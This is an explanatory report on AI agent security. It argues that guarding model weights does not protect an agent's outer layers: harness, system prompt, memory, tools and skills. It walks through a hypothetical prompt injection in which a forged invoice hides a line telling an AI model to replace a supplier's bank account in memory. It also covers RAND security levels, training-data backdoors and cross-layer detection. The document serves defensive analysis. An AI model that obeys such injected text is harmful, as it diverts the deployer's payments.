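# Why securing model weights does not secure an AI agent's behavior

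## The parts of an AI agent: weights, harness, memory, tools and skills

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps toward a goal, such as fixing a program, researching a question or handling a company's mail. The model's weights are a very large set of numbers that a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic produces through long and expensive training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so governments and AI companies have built much of their security policy for advanced AI around preventing their theft. An agent's actions also depend on the instructions it starts from, the notes it has saved, the tools it can call, and the program that connects all of these parts. People can change any of these without changing the weights.

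California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs (archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). After training, the weights don't change until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own takes text in, produces text out and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can output a request to use a tool but cannot carry out the request.

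A model's **context window** is the text available to the model at one step. Its maximum size is counted in tokens (words or fragments of words) and covers both input and output. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request and so fill the window. Because of this limit, something has to select which text to include.

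The **system prompt** contains the operator's standing instructions and sits near the front of the context window, ahead of the user's request. Codex loads these instructions from a text file bundled with the program, and a line in a settings file can substitute a different file.

The **harness** is the software around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides when to continue or stop. The word has no settled meaning. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after a staff member asked around at a 2026 research conference and got several conflicting explanations. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the program that runs the loop, while others call everything except the model the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and adds that a test of "an agent" always tests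 the harness and model together. The narrow sense, which covers only the controlling software, is useful because it separates the program from the text and data it handles. "Outer layers" can then refer to everything except the weights that shapes an agent's actions.

A **memory store** holds notes or records that the harness puts back into the context window in later sessions. A session is one continuous run of work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible contents into four kinds: the state of the current task, records of earlier runs, general knowledge, and facts about particular users.

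A **tool registry** is the list of functions or outside services an agent may call, along with the descriptions the model reads. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is a widely used standard for such lists, and developers now download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. In the specification's *Tools* chapter (2026), an entry has a unique name, a description of what the tool does and a schema that formally states the inputs the tool accepts. The list can change, and a server can notify the harness when it does.

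A **skill** is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task. According to Anthropic, the simplest skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, and the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. The agent loads the full text only when a task requires it, which the open Agent Skills standard calls progressive disclosure. Zhou and colleagues distinguish tools, which expose operations, from skills, which set out how to do a class of tasks with the operations available. For example, a function that transfers money is a tool, and an office's procedure for checking an invoice before anyone transfers money is a skill.

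Zhou and colleagues describe how, since about 2022, developers have moved more of an agent's abilities outside the model's weights. At first, researchers identified a model's abilities with its weights, so updating a single fact, such as who leads a country, meant retraining or editing the model and risking side effects elsewhere. Attention then moved to the context. Worked examples, role descriptions and retrieved documents changed what a frozen model did, at far lower cost than retraining, but nothing carried over from one session to the next. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early projects, put a model in a loop with a task queue and persistent memory, and later systems added tool registries, skills, approval steps and isolated workspaces. Each stage built on the earlier ones, so weights still matter in the most elaborate agents. The review is an interpretation of the literature and of product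 designs, and measuring how much the harness contributes would take controlled comparisons. But it argues persuasively that developers moved knowledge and procedures out of the weights because text and code are easier to inspect, replace and tailor to one customer. They are also easier to inspect and change for anyone else who gains write access.

### One step of the agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's part of it as

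a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t) )

The subscript t counts steps. The agent's state at step t is s_t, which includes the full context window and any persistent memory. The letter c stands for the harness's procedure for building context, so c(s_t) is the part of the state that the harness gives the model at that step. The letter π (pi) denotes the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action, and its subscript θ (theta) denotes the weights. The dot stands for "any action", and the vertical bar means "given". The tilde means "drawn at random from". The model samples its output, so it can respond differently to the same text each time. The sampled action, a_t, is a tool request or a message to the user.

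The harness then executes the action and collects an observation, o_t, such as the contents of a file or an error message. Its remaining job is to update the state, which one can write as

s_(t+1) = C_H(s_t, a_t, o_t)

where C is the controller that the harness implements and H is the harness's particular configuration. In Codex the update is mostly a matter of appending. Bolin describes how the program adds the model's tool request and the tool's output to the end of the previous input and queries the model again, until a response arrives that contains no tool request. When the input passes a set length, the program swaps it for a shorter list of items meant to represent the conversation so far.

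Training fixes only θ in these two lines. The context procedure c, the controller C_H, the contents of s_t and the set of actions that can have any effect all lie outside the weights. A model may output a request for any tool, but under the Model Context Protocol, a request for a tool that is not on the server's list produces only an error. The model receives c(s_t) rather than s_t itself, so if the harness leaves a record out of c(s_t), the model cannot use that record at that step.

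A model can notice and repair a mistake within one long response, so Zhang and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that it can correct itself only through the feedback the harness supplies. But nothing from a response reaches the next step unless the harness carries it over. This includes the model's reasoning, which Codex sends back to the model as another input item.

The weights θ still matter. Two models given the same context will assign different probabilities to the same actions, and a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests makes those actions less likely across a wide range of contexts. But under the formula, the weights alone do not determine an agent's behavior. Hugging Face draws the same conclusion in its entry on "policy", explaining that training puts part of the policy into the weights and the rest depends on prompts, tools, memory and the execution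 loop.

### An ordinary invoice

Suppose a small furniture maker runs an office assistant on a commercial model. The model's developer trained the weights. The furniture maker, as the deployer (the party that builds or runs an agent on the model), chose the rest. The assistant reads the firm's mail, remembers its suppliers, can make payments through the bank, and has an installed invoice skill. Under its system prompt, it may pay only suppliers on file and must pass anything above €2,500 to the bookkeeper. One morning the bookkeeper types, "Please deal with the new mail."

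1. The harness assembles the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions (read mail, search notes, save a note, make a payment), the name and description of the invoice skill, and the bookkeeper's request. The model outputs a call to the mail tool. The harness runs it and adds the result to the state: a message from Brandt Timber with an invoice for €1,840 and a bank account number.
2. With the message now in context, the model requests the full text of the invoice skill. The harness loads a procedure of five lines: find the supplier in the notes, compare account numbers, check that the amount is normal, pay, record the payment.
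3. The model calls the note search for "Brandt Timber". Back comes an entry from March, which lists monthly deliveries, invoices of €1,500 to €2,000 and an account ending in 4471.
4. The account numbers match and the amount is normal, so the model outputs a payment request. The harness checks the sum against a limit in its own settings and passes the request to the bank, which returns a confirmation.
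5. The model calls the save-note tool, and the memory store gains a line recording the invoice as paid.
6. The model writes a short report to the bookkeeper. It contains no tool request, and the harness ends the turn.

In this example, the weights let the model recognize an invoice, connect it with the skill's description and follow the procedure in order. The account number, the normal range, the procedure and the ability to make payments came from the outer layers. The €2,500 limit appears in the system prompt, where it makes a larger payment less probable under π_θ, and again in the harness settings, where it blocks a larger payment whatever the model outputs.

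The layers also differ in who can alter them and in how long an alteration lasts. Products vary, but the usual arrangement looks like this, with the context window included for contrast:

| Layer | What it holds | Who can write to it | How often it changes | Does a change survive the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers learned in training | The developer, through training | With each new model version | Yes |
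| Harness | Code and settings for building context, running tools, checking permissions and stopping | The harness's maker; the deployer | With software updates; settings at any time | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The deployer; the harness, which adds skill names and descriptions | Whenever someone edits it or installs a skill | Yes |
| Memory store | Notes on past work, facts, users | The agent; the harness; the deployer; sometimes users | During any session | Yes |
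| Tool registry | Names, descriptions and input schemas of tools | The deployer; whoever runs a connected tool server | When someone adds a tool or a server changes its list, even mid-conversation | Yes, until the next change |
| Skills | Instructions, scripts, reference files | The skill's author; whoever can edit the folder, which may include the agent | At installation and with each update | Yes |
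| Context window | Everything the model can see at one step | The harness, from all the layers above plus users and outside material | Every step | No, unless the harness or the agent saves part of it |

Only the first row has a single writer. Several other rows have writers the deployer has never met, such as the author of a downloaded skill or the company behind a tool server.

### Prompt injection

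Some outsiders can change an agent's behavior without write access by using prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in material the agent reads and treats as commands. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between direct injection, where the attacker addresses the agent through its own input channel, and indirect injection, where the instructions are in web pages, documents, emails, files or tool responses.

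The attack works because the harness builds c(s_t) by putting the operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email into one window as text. Harnesses do label these items. In Codex, each item has a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant, to indicate how much weight the model should give each item. But the model has to apply this ranking through the same probabilities that govern the rest of its output, so a label makes the model less likely to obey a stranger without ruling this out. Defenses outside the model also exist, but they have limits too.

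An injected instruction can spread from one part of an agent to another. Baek and colleagues give the example of a malicious document that distorts an agent's reasoning, persists in its memory and then triggers an unauthorized action. They surveyed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that attacked working agents and released code, prompts or data. Most of those tests attacked a single agent through prompts, memory and tools, which is close to the office assistant's situation.

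Suppose the message from Brandt Timber was forged, and the forger added a line in white type on a white background asking any AI system handling the mail to replace the supplier's account number on file. That line is in the context window from step 2 onward. If the model complies, the save-note tool writes the new number into the memory store, where it remains after the session ends. When a second forged invoice arrives the following month, the assistant follows its skill exactly, compares the account number on the invoice with the one in its notes, and finds that they match.

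## What weight security protects and why it came first

The forger of the Brandt Timber invoices altered one line in a memory store without accessing the model's weights. Weight security protects against a different danger, the theft of the weights themselves. Once a thief runs a copy on other computers, the developer cannot see what the thief asks the model to do, cut off the thief's access or get the file back.

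Some of a commercial model's safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights file. For example, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on Anthropic's own document, the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, which are separate programs that screen out dangerous uses, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's, and could run the model without any classifiers. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could weaken those refusals by training it further.

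*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), noted that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. It also introduced the five security levels that AI companies, their critics and standards bodies now use to discuss how well a developer guards its models.

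### Why RAND chose the weights

RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. The first is that they contain the result of almost everything expensive about a model. The computing time alone reportedly cost $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing the weights would also require the training data and the developer's improvements to the training process. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), which they might be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

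The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than the architecture or the training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers have to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer has little control over who else can get it. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage. Many people use them, but hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, because a researcher can send text to the model and study its output through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult.

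Because the file is so large, limiting outgoing traffic is also a crude but strong defense. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and a hardware device limits all outgoing traffic from the servers to one megabyte per second. Copying the file would take about 23 days, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very burdensome for legitimate users.

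Both reasons are sound when the danger is theft. But the second concerns what a company can guard, and that has no bearing on which part of a deployed agent most affects its actions. A size limit on outgoing data does not stop a forged account number, which is incoming and only a few bytes long.

### Attackers, methods and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, where each class can do everything the class below it can. It then listed 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that could help someone reach and copy the weights. These vectors include breaking into software that nobody has updated, bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and a military takeover of the site. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give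 an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method is for each class of attacker against an average technology company with ordinary protections. RAND used the scores to build its levels. If a class of attacker scored above 1 on a method, the level meant to stop that class includes the measures against that method, unless a lower level already has them. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

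| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of measures at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who gains access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only; monitoring of all copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
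| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output; chips that keep weights unreadable to the rest of the machine; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage; eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 must also have everything in SL1 to SL3. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an attacker can steal the weights from a forgotten second copy on a poorly protected server, even if security is excellent everywhere else.

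The framework is based on expert judgment, and its upper levels are much less certain than its lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but above that, some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and it concluded in 2024 that achieving this was not yet possible.

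### Theft only, and only of closed models

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It excluded the secrecy of source code, training data and architecture, as well as integrity (preventing unauthorized changes to an asset) and the misuse of legitimate access to a model. RAND acknowledged that all of these matter, so it would be unfair to read its security levels as a claim that a company with well-guarded weights has a safe product.

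RAND's list includes prompt injection only if it makes a system run an attacker's code, because running code can help the attacker reach the weights. The hidden line in the Brandt Timber message doesn't run any of the forger's code, so it falls outside the framework.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes how an unauthorized group used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April of that year, on the day the company launched its limited-release program. The group did not need to copy the weights to use a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. This was a serious failure, but a developer can shut off access to its own servers once it finds the intruders. It cannot shut off a stolen copy of the weights, which is still the best argument for having protected them first.

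RAND also excluded models whose developers have released the weights to the public. It argued that securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model, and that the decision to control access has to come before release. If the furniture maker had built its assistant on an openly released model, weight secrecy would not make the assistant any safer. The firm would have to rely on the model's training and on its own outer layers.

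RAND's conclusion is right about secrecy but too broad as a general rule. The furniture maker would still want to know that the file on its server is the one the developer published, because an attacker who swapped in altered weights could change how the assistant behaves.

### The draft standard for level 5

Two documents from 2026 extend RAND's framework, one to the most capable attackers and the other to a different asset. The first, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a preliminary draft of the measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

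The design by Thiergart and colleagues is a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the machines that work directly with the weights are kept in isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. This limit depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output that has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls if that changes.

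The draft covers more than RAND's study did. Its goals include integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and its list of critical assets includes research software and a model's inputs and outputs. Data from outside must be held in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. This check applies to prompts, code and configuration files, so a skill or a harness update from an outside supplier would have to pass it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for detecting hostile content cannot stop sophisticated attackers, so the check's value is uncertain.

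The draft only partly protects the outer layers of a deployed agent. It has no controls specific to memory stores, tool registries or skills. The screening applies to data that moves from one security domain to another, so it would not catch a harmful note that an agent wrote inside the network and read back the next day. The network also has no publicly accessible components, so the furniture maker's assistant, which reads mail from strangers, could not run there.

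These gaps partly reflect the draft's purpose. It is mainly meant for an AI company whose models do AI research internally, where the agents never deal with the public. It is also deliberately incomplete, and Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address more directly models that might sabotage research or copy their own weights out.

### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

The second extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Protecting an insight at a given level also requires suitable protection for the weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A company can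 still choose different targets for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

Insights are harder to guard because they have no single location. The same training method may exist in code, internal documents and the heads of several researchers, and a short conversation can give some insights away. The main defense Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is therefore compartmentalization, which means limiting how many people and systems have all the information.

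Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Techniques applied after training are an exception because they need few of these resources. A small team could combine a stolen harness design with a freely available model and get much more out of that model, without stealing any weights.

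The report covers the outer layers here, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count "scaffolding and harnesses" among the insights worth protecting. But the danger they address is disclosure, such as the mistaken release in March 2026 of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists among the company's security lapses. The report deals with integrity only where it affects secrecy. Restricting who can open a code repository usually also reduces how many people can alter it, so a harness gains some protection as a side effect. However, the report's measures are for leading AI developers and would not cover the settings, supplier notes and invoice skill on the furniture maker's own systems.

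US standards work in 2026 has also focused on infrastructure. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, scheduled talks on the level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3 for a July workshop on AI data center security. That month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft study of threats to the facilities where companies train and run models.

### The levels companies have reached

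In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said that the level each company had reached was not publicly stated anywhere. She added that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice that would fail even SL2.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are broadly at SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states. It credits Anthropic with some more advanced measures. The company allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it does this in the network, while SL4 requires it to be done in hardware. Because the levels are cumulative, these measures alone don't place a company at SL4.

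SL3 may be a generous estimate. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025 so that the security standard it then applied to its most capable models did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders under state pressure or control. The commentator Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of the policy requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. An industry recommendation is weaker evidence of Anthropic's own security than an outside test of its defenses would be.

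The other companies' statements are no easier to verify. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2. It finds the claim credible but considers SL2 inadequate for the risks of the models then available. It also reports xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated attacker not backed by a state, which it calls very implausible. The public evidence is consistent with security between SL2 and SL3, with a few stronger measures at Anthropic. It does not show that any company could stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

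## The argument that protected weights do not guarantee protected behavior

Security engineers usually divide their work into three goals. **Confidentiality** means keeping unauthorized people from reading or copying an asset. **Integrity** means keeping them from changing it. **Availability** means the asset works when its users need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report with recommendations for the US government, notes that companies already have a strong commercial reason to protect availability, because outages cost them revenue.

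A system can fail at one goal while meeting the other two. If a competitor copies the furniture maker's supplier notes, the firm loses confidentiality, but the notes are still correct and the assistant still pays the right accounts. The forger who changed Brandt Timber's account number damaged the notes' integrity without needing to read them, and the assistant now pays the wrong account. If somebody sends so much mail that the assistant never gets through it, the firm loses availability, but its notes stay secret and correct.

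Stealing weights breaches confidentiality, but it leaves the original file unchanged and the developer's service running. Prompt injection breaches integrity, and *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, lists it as a failure of input integrity, the same category as the faulty sensor data behind a fatal Boeing 737 MAX crash. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies integrity to an agent's plans, its memory and the parameters of its tool calls, none of which are in the weights file.

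### Four premises

The case for looking beyond the weights can be put as four premises:

1. An agent's action depends on its weights, its context and the tools available to it.
2. People with no access to the weights can write to the context and the tools.
3. Such writes can change actions that matter, such as payments.
4. The measures that guard the weights neither prevent nor detect those writes.

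If all four are true, an attacker can make an agent do harm even when its weights are perfectly secure. The argument concludes only that protected weights do not guarantee protected behavior, so it requires only some writes of this kind to succeed.

The first premise restates the agent loop and does not make the weights any less important. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) points out that an insider who can alter a model's weights before deployment gains control of any agent that later runs on them.

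The second premise holds for almost any useful agent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists who can reach which parts of an agent, from the operators who choose its tool servers to anyone who writes a web page it reads. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that tools, search indexes and prompt templates may come from separate providers that update them on different schedules. An agent with fixed tools and no outside input would be an exception, but it could not do tasks such as reading mail.

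### What training can resist

The third premise has experimental support. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work by Patlan and colleagues on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency. They found that small corruptions of an agent's memory could lead it to make unauthorized transactions.

The obvious objection is that a developer can train a model to resist hostile text. Let c be the original context, c′ the altered one and a the harmful action. The effect of the alteration is then

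π_θ(a | c′) − π_θ(a | c)

The weights θ appear in both terms, so better training can shrink the difference, perhaps to almost nothing for a crude instruction hidden in an email. An agent's behavior therefore depends on the weights as well as the outer layers, and an edit that is harmless with one model can do damage with another.

But training cannot teach the model to tell a forged note from a real one when the text is identical. Suppose Brandt Timber really had changed banks, and the bookkeeper had updated the note. The assistant's context could then be word for word the same as it is after the forgery. The same weights given the same text produce the same probabilities, so a model that refuses to pay the forger also refuses to pay the real supplier. Training could make the assistant check with the bookkeeper before every payment, but that would include all the honest ones. To distinguish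 the two cases, the harness has to supply more information, such as a record of who wrote the note.

Training helps even less if an attacker changes the code behind the payment tool. The model requests a payment to the correct account, but the tool sends the money somewhere else, and the model's input may never show any sign of the change.

### Controls that protect more than the weights

The fourth premise is too broad, because some measures for guarding weights also protect code. RAND's SL2 calls for developers to restrict and log access to any code or configuration files that affect the system's security. SL3 requires an insider threat program and frequent comparisons of the system's configuration with a known good version (a "gold image"). If a developer keeps its harness on the same servers, an employee who tampered with it would have to get past these controls.

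Secure hardware can protect more than the weights. *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running agents on local devices, also treats the system prompt, the orchestration rules and the code that manages memory as assets to protect. It relies on confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that hardware of this kind could stop a compromised host computer from altering an agent's memory, but calls this protection only partial. For example, an attacker might replace the memory with an older copy, which takes separate methods to prevent. The hardware also cannot detect that a note the agent saved in the normal way came from a forged email.

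Even a very secure server has to accept input. One of the interfaces RAND recommends at SL3 is open to ordinary users, accepts only text and returns only the model's output. A hostile instruction is text, so it passes through. The developer's controls also cover only the developer's systems, and the furniture maker keeps its supplier notes on its own systems.

These objections do not refute a narrower version of the premise, which is enough to support the conclusion. Guarding the weights does not prevent or detect writes that arrive through channels the agent has to keep open, or writes made on systems the developer does not run.

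### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies regularly compare the hash of the model they are running with a reference value. This would catch a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the real weights with a poisoned set. The check is practical because, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes, a deployed model's weights stay the same across millions of requests.

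A match shows that the weights have not changed since the reference was recorded. If an attacker had poisoned the model before then, a match means the company is still running the poisoned model. The calculation uses only the weights, so its result stays the same when the forger changes the supplier note.

Banerjee and Aarne recognize part of this problem. They want separate proof that the system prompt in use is the claimed one, since an attacker could swap in a prompt containing the phrase that activates a hidden behavior. A deployer could also hash the agent's skills and harness code. Memory is harder to verify because the agent changes it during normal work. Banerjee and Aarne describe the same difficulty with weights during training, when constant updates leave no stable reference to compare against.

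### Poisoned training data and later tampering

Banerjee and Aarne argue that no framework equivalent to RAND's exists for integrity. They say nobody has mapped the threats, defined security levels or given concrete guidance on defense. This is slightly overstated. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers both corrupted models and attacks on running agents, such as prompt injection, and the draft standard for level 5 includes integrity among its goals. But graded integrity levels are still missing, and Banerjee and Aarne ask NIST to define them. They propose three levels to match SL3, SL4 and SL5, for attackers with budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and about $1 billion. They list subjects the standard should cover and leave the detailed measures for each level to NIST.

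In this argument, the main danger is poisoned training data. Much of this data comes from public websites, so an outsider can plant material without breaking into anything, and the poisoning leaves no obvious trace in the finished weights. The evidence cited is research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a harmful behavior that appears only in response to a trigger.

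An attacker can offset filtering by planting more poison. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that the 250-document result holds for models far larger than the ones in the experiment.

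Poisoning can affect everyone who uses a model, but the attacker has little control over it. The planted text may not survive filtering, and later training may remove its effects. Banerjee also argues in an earlier essay that a backdoor with a common trigger would probably be noticed before release, while one with an obscure trigger would affect few users. Someone who tampers with a deployed agent usually reaches fewer people, but can choose the target, see whether the attack worked and try again.

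The likely attackers differ as well. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because corrupting a model pays poorly compared with ransomware or data theft. But the invoice forger is one of these criminals, and can make good money by changing an account number. Their ranking is reasonable when the threat is a state trying to corrupt a leading model, but it would be a poor guide for a small firm deciding how to protect its office assistant.

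### Detection across layers

Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent has "zero detection power" against an attack confined to another layer. This claim would support the fourth premise. The seven layers in Chu's survey are the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the software supply chain, and governance.

The proof needs two assumptions. The control must be "pure", meaning that whether it raises an alert depends only on data from its own layer. The attack must also be localized, so that it leaves the data at every other layer statistically unchanged. Call the control d, its layer's data X, and the attack b. Since d reads only X, and X has the same distribution with or without b,

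Pr(d alerts | b) = Pr(d alerts | no attack)

The control may still raise false alarms, but the attack doesn't make an alert more likely. The result is correct and nearly restates its assumptions, since a detector cannot detect a change in something it never checks.

When someone edits a supplier note, a hash check on the weights meets both of the theorem's assumptions, because the check reads only the weights and the edit does not change them. The theorem therefore supports the narrower fourth premise.

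Many other controls fit less well. Chu says that most deployed defenses read from a single layer, but a monitor that compares an agent's saved notes with its later payments reads from two. The assumption about the attack is even more restrictive. A false account number may go unnoticed in memory for weeks, but it does no harm until the harness copies it into the context and the model puts it in a payment request. By then the attack has changed data at other layers, so a control that examines only payment requests could flag an account the firm has never paid before without reading the memory store.

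Chu acknowledges that the theorem excludes controls with access to several layers, attacks that span layers, and training that changes how the model reasons. These exclusions cover a large share of realistic cases, including Chu's three main examples of attack chains, which all cross at least two layers. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a weight check to protect memory, but it doesn't show that every layer needs its own detector.

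### Theft and tampering compared

| | Theft of the weights | Tampering with the outer layers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Permanent once a copy is outside the developer's control | The deployer can restore a clean version if it has one, but some completed actions are permanent |
| Scale | Every use that the thief, or anyone the thief supplies, makes of the model | Usually one deployment, but many if the attacker alters a shared component |
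| Cost to the attacker | High at a well-guarded company, then low for each further use | Sometimes a single email; much more for well-guarded code |
| Time to detection | Possibly never | Depends on how soon someone notices the harm or checks the records |

Schneier counts the undo button and the reboot as integrity features because both return a system to an earlier state. The furniture maker can restore last month's notes in minutes if it knows which version was clean, though it may not get back the money it has already sent. No similar step can undo the theft of model weights.

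*AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses that stealing a model can do harm on a larger scale than manipulating it through its input, because a thief could distribute an unrestricted copy widely, while the unsafe behavior caused by manipulation may be temporary. It is more likely to be temporary when the manipulation is confined to a single conversation than when it poisons a memory store. Tampering can also spread through shared software. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an ordinary software product that went out to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies.

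Banerjee and Aarne's attacker classes give a rough idea of what stealing the weights would take. Defeating a company that really met SL3 would require something like a standard state operation, with about 100 people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, whereas the forger needed one convincing email. However, the thief mostly spends this once and can then use the model for anything, while the forger has to find another victim.

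Weight theft and memory poisoning are both hard to detect. Copying the weights leaves the original file intact, so checking its hash cannot reveal theft either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, evidently not counting the leaks RAND cited. That is weak reassurance, since RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years. The SolarWinds code went unnoticed for 14 months. Chu points out that a poisoned memory entry looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another, so neither session contains the whole attack. The furniture maker would probably discover the attack when Brandt Timber asked about its unpaid invoice.

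Weight theft and prompt injection can also lead to each other. A thief with a private copy of the weights can test hostile emails on it until one works, without the developer seeing any of the attempts. Prompt injection that runs code, which is on RAND's list, can give an attacker a route to the weights if the agent works inside the company that stores them.

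## How much an agent's results depend on the harness around the model

The case for looking beyond the weights requires only that some edits to the outer layers succeed, so it leaves open how large their effects are. How much an agent's results vary among ordinary harnesses, the kind that companies release and customers choose between, is a separate question from how much one deliberate change can affect a particular action, such as a payment to the wrong account. Researchers repeatedly studied the variation among ordinary harnesses in 2026, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from which models and harnesses they compared. None of these comparisons shows how much one deliberate change can affect a particular action.

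### Splitting a score into model, harness and interaction

Suppose every model in a study runs in every harness on the same tasks. Let y_mh be the score of model m in harness h. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents doing medical work, split such scores into parts. Without their extra term for variation between repeated runs, the split is

y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

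Here μ (mu) is the average of all the scores. The model effect α_m is model m's average across harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect β_h is harness h's average across models minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is how much better or worse model m does in harness h than μ, α_m and β_h together predict. Squaring each of the three effects and summing the squares over all model-harness pairs gives three amounts that add up to the total variation, so each can be stated as a share of it.

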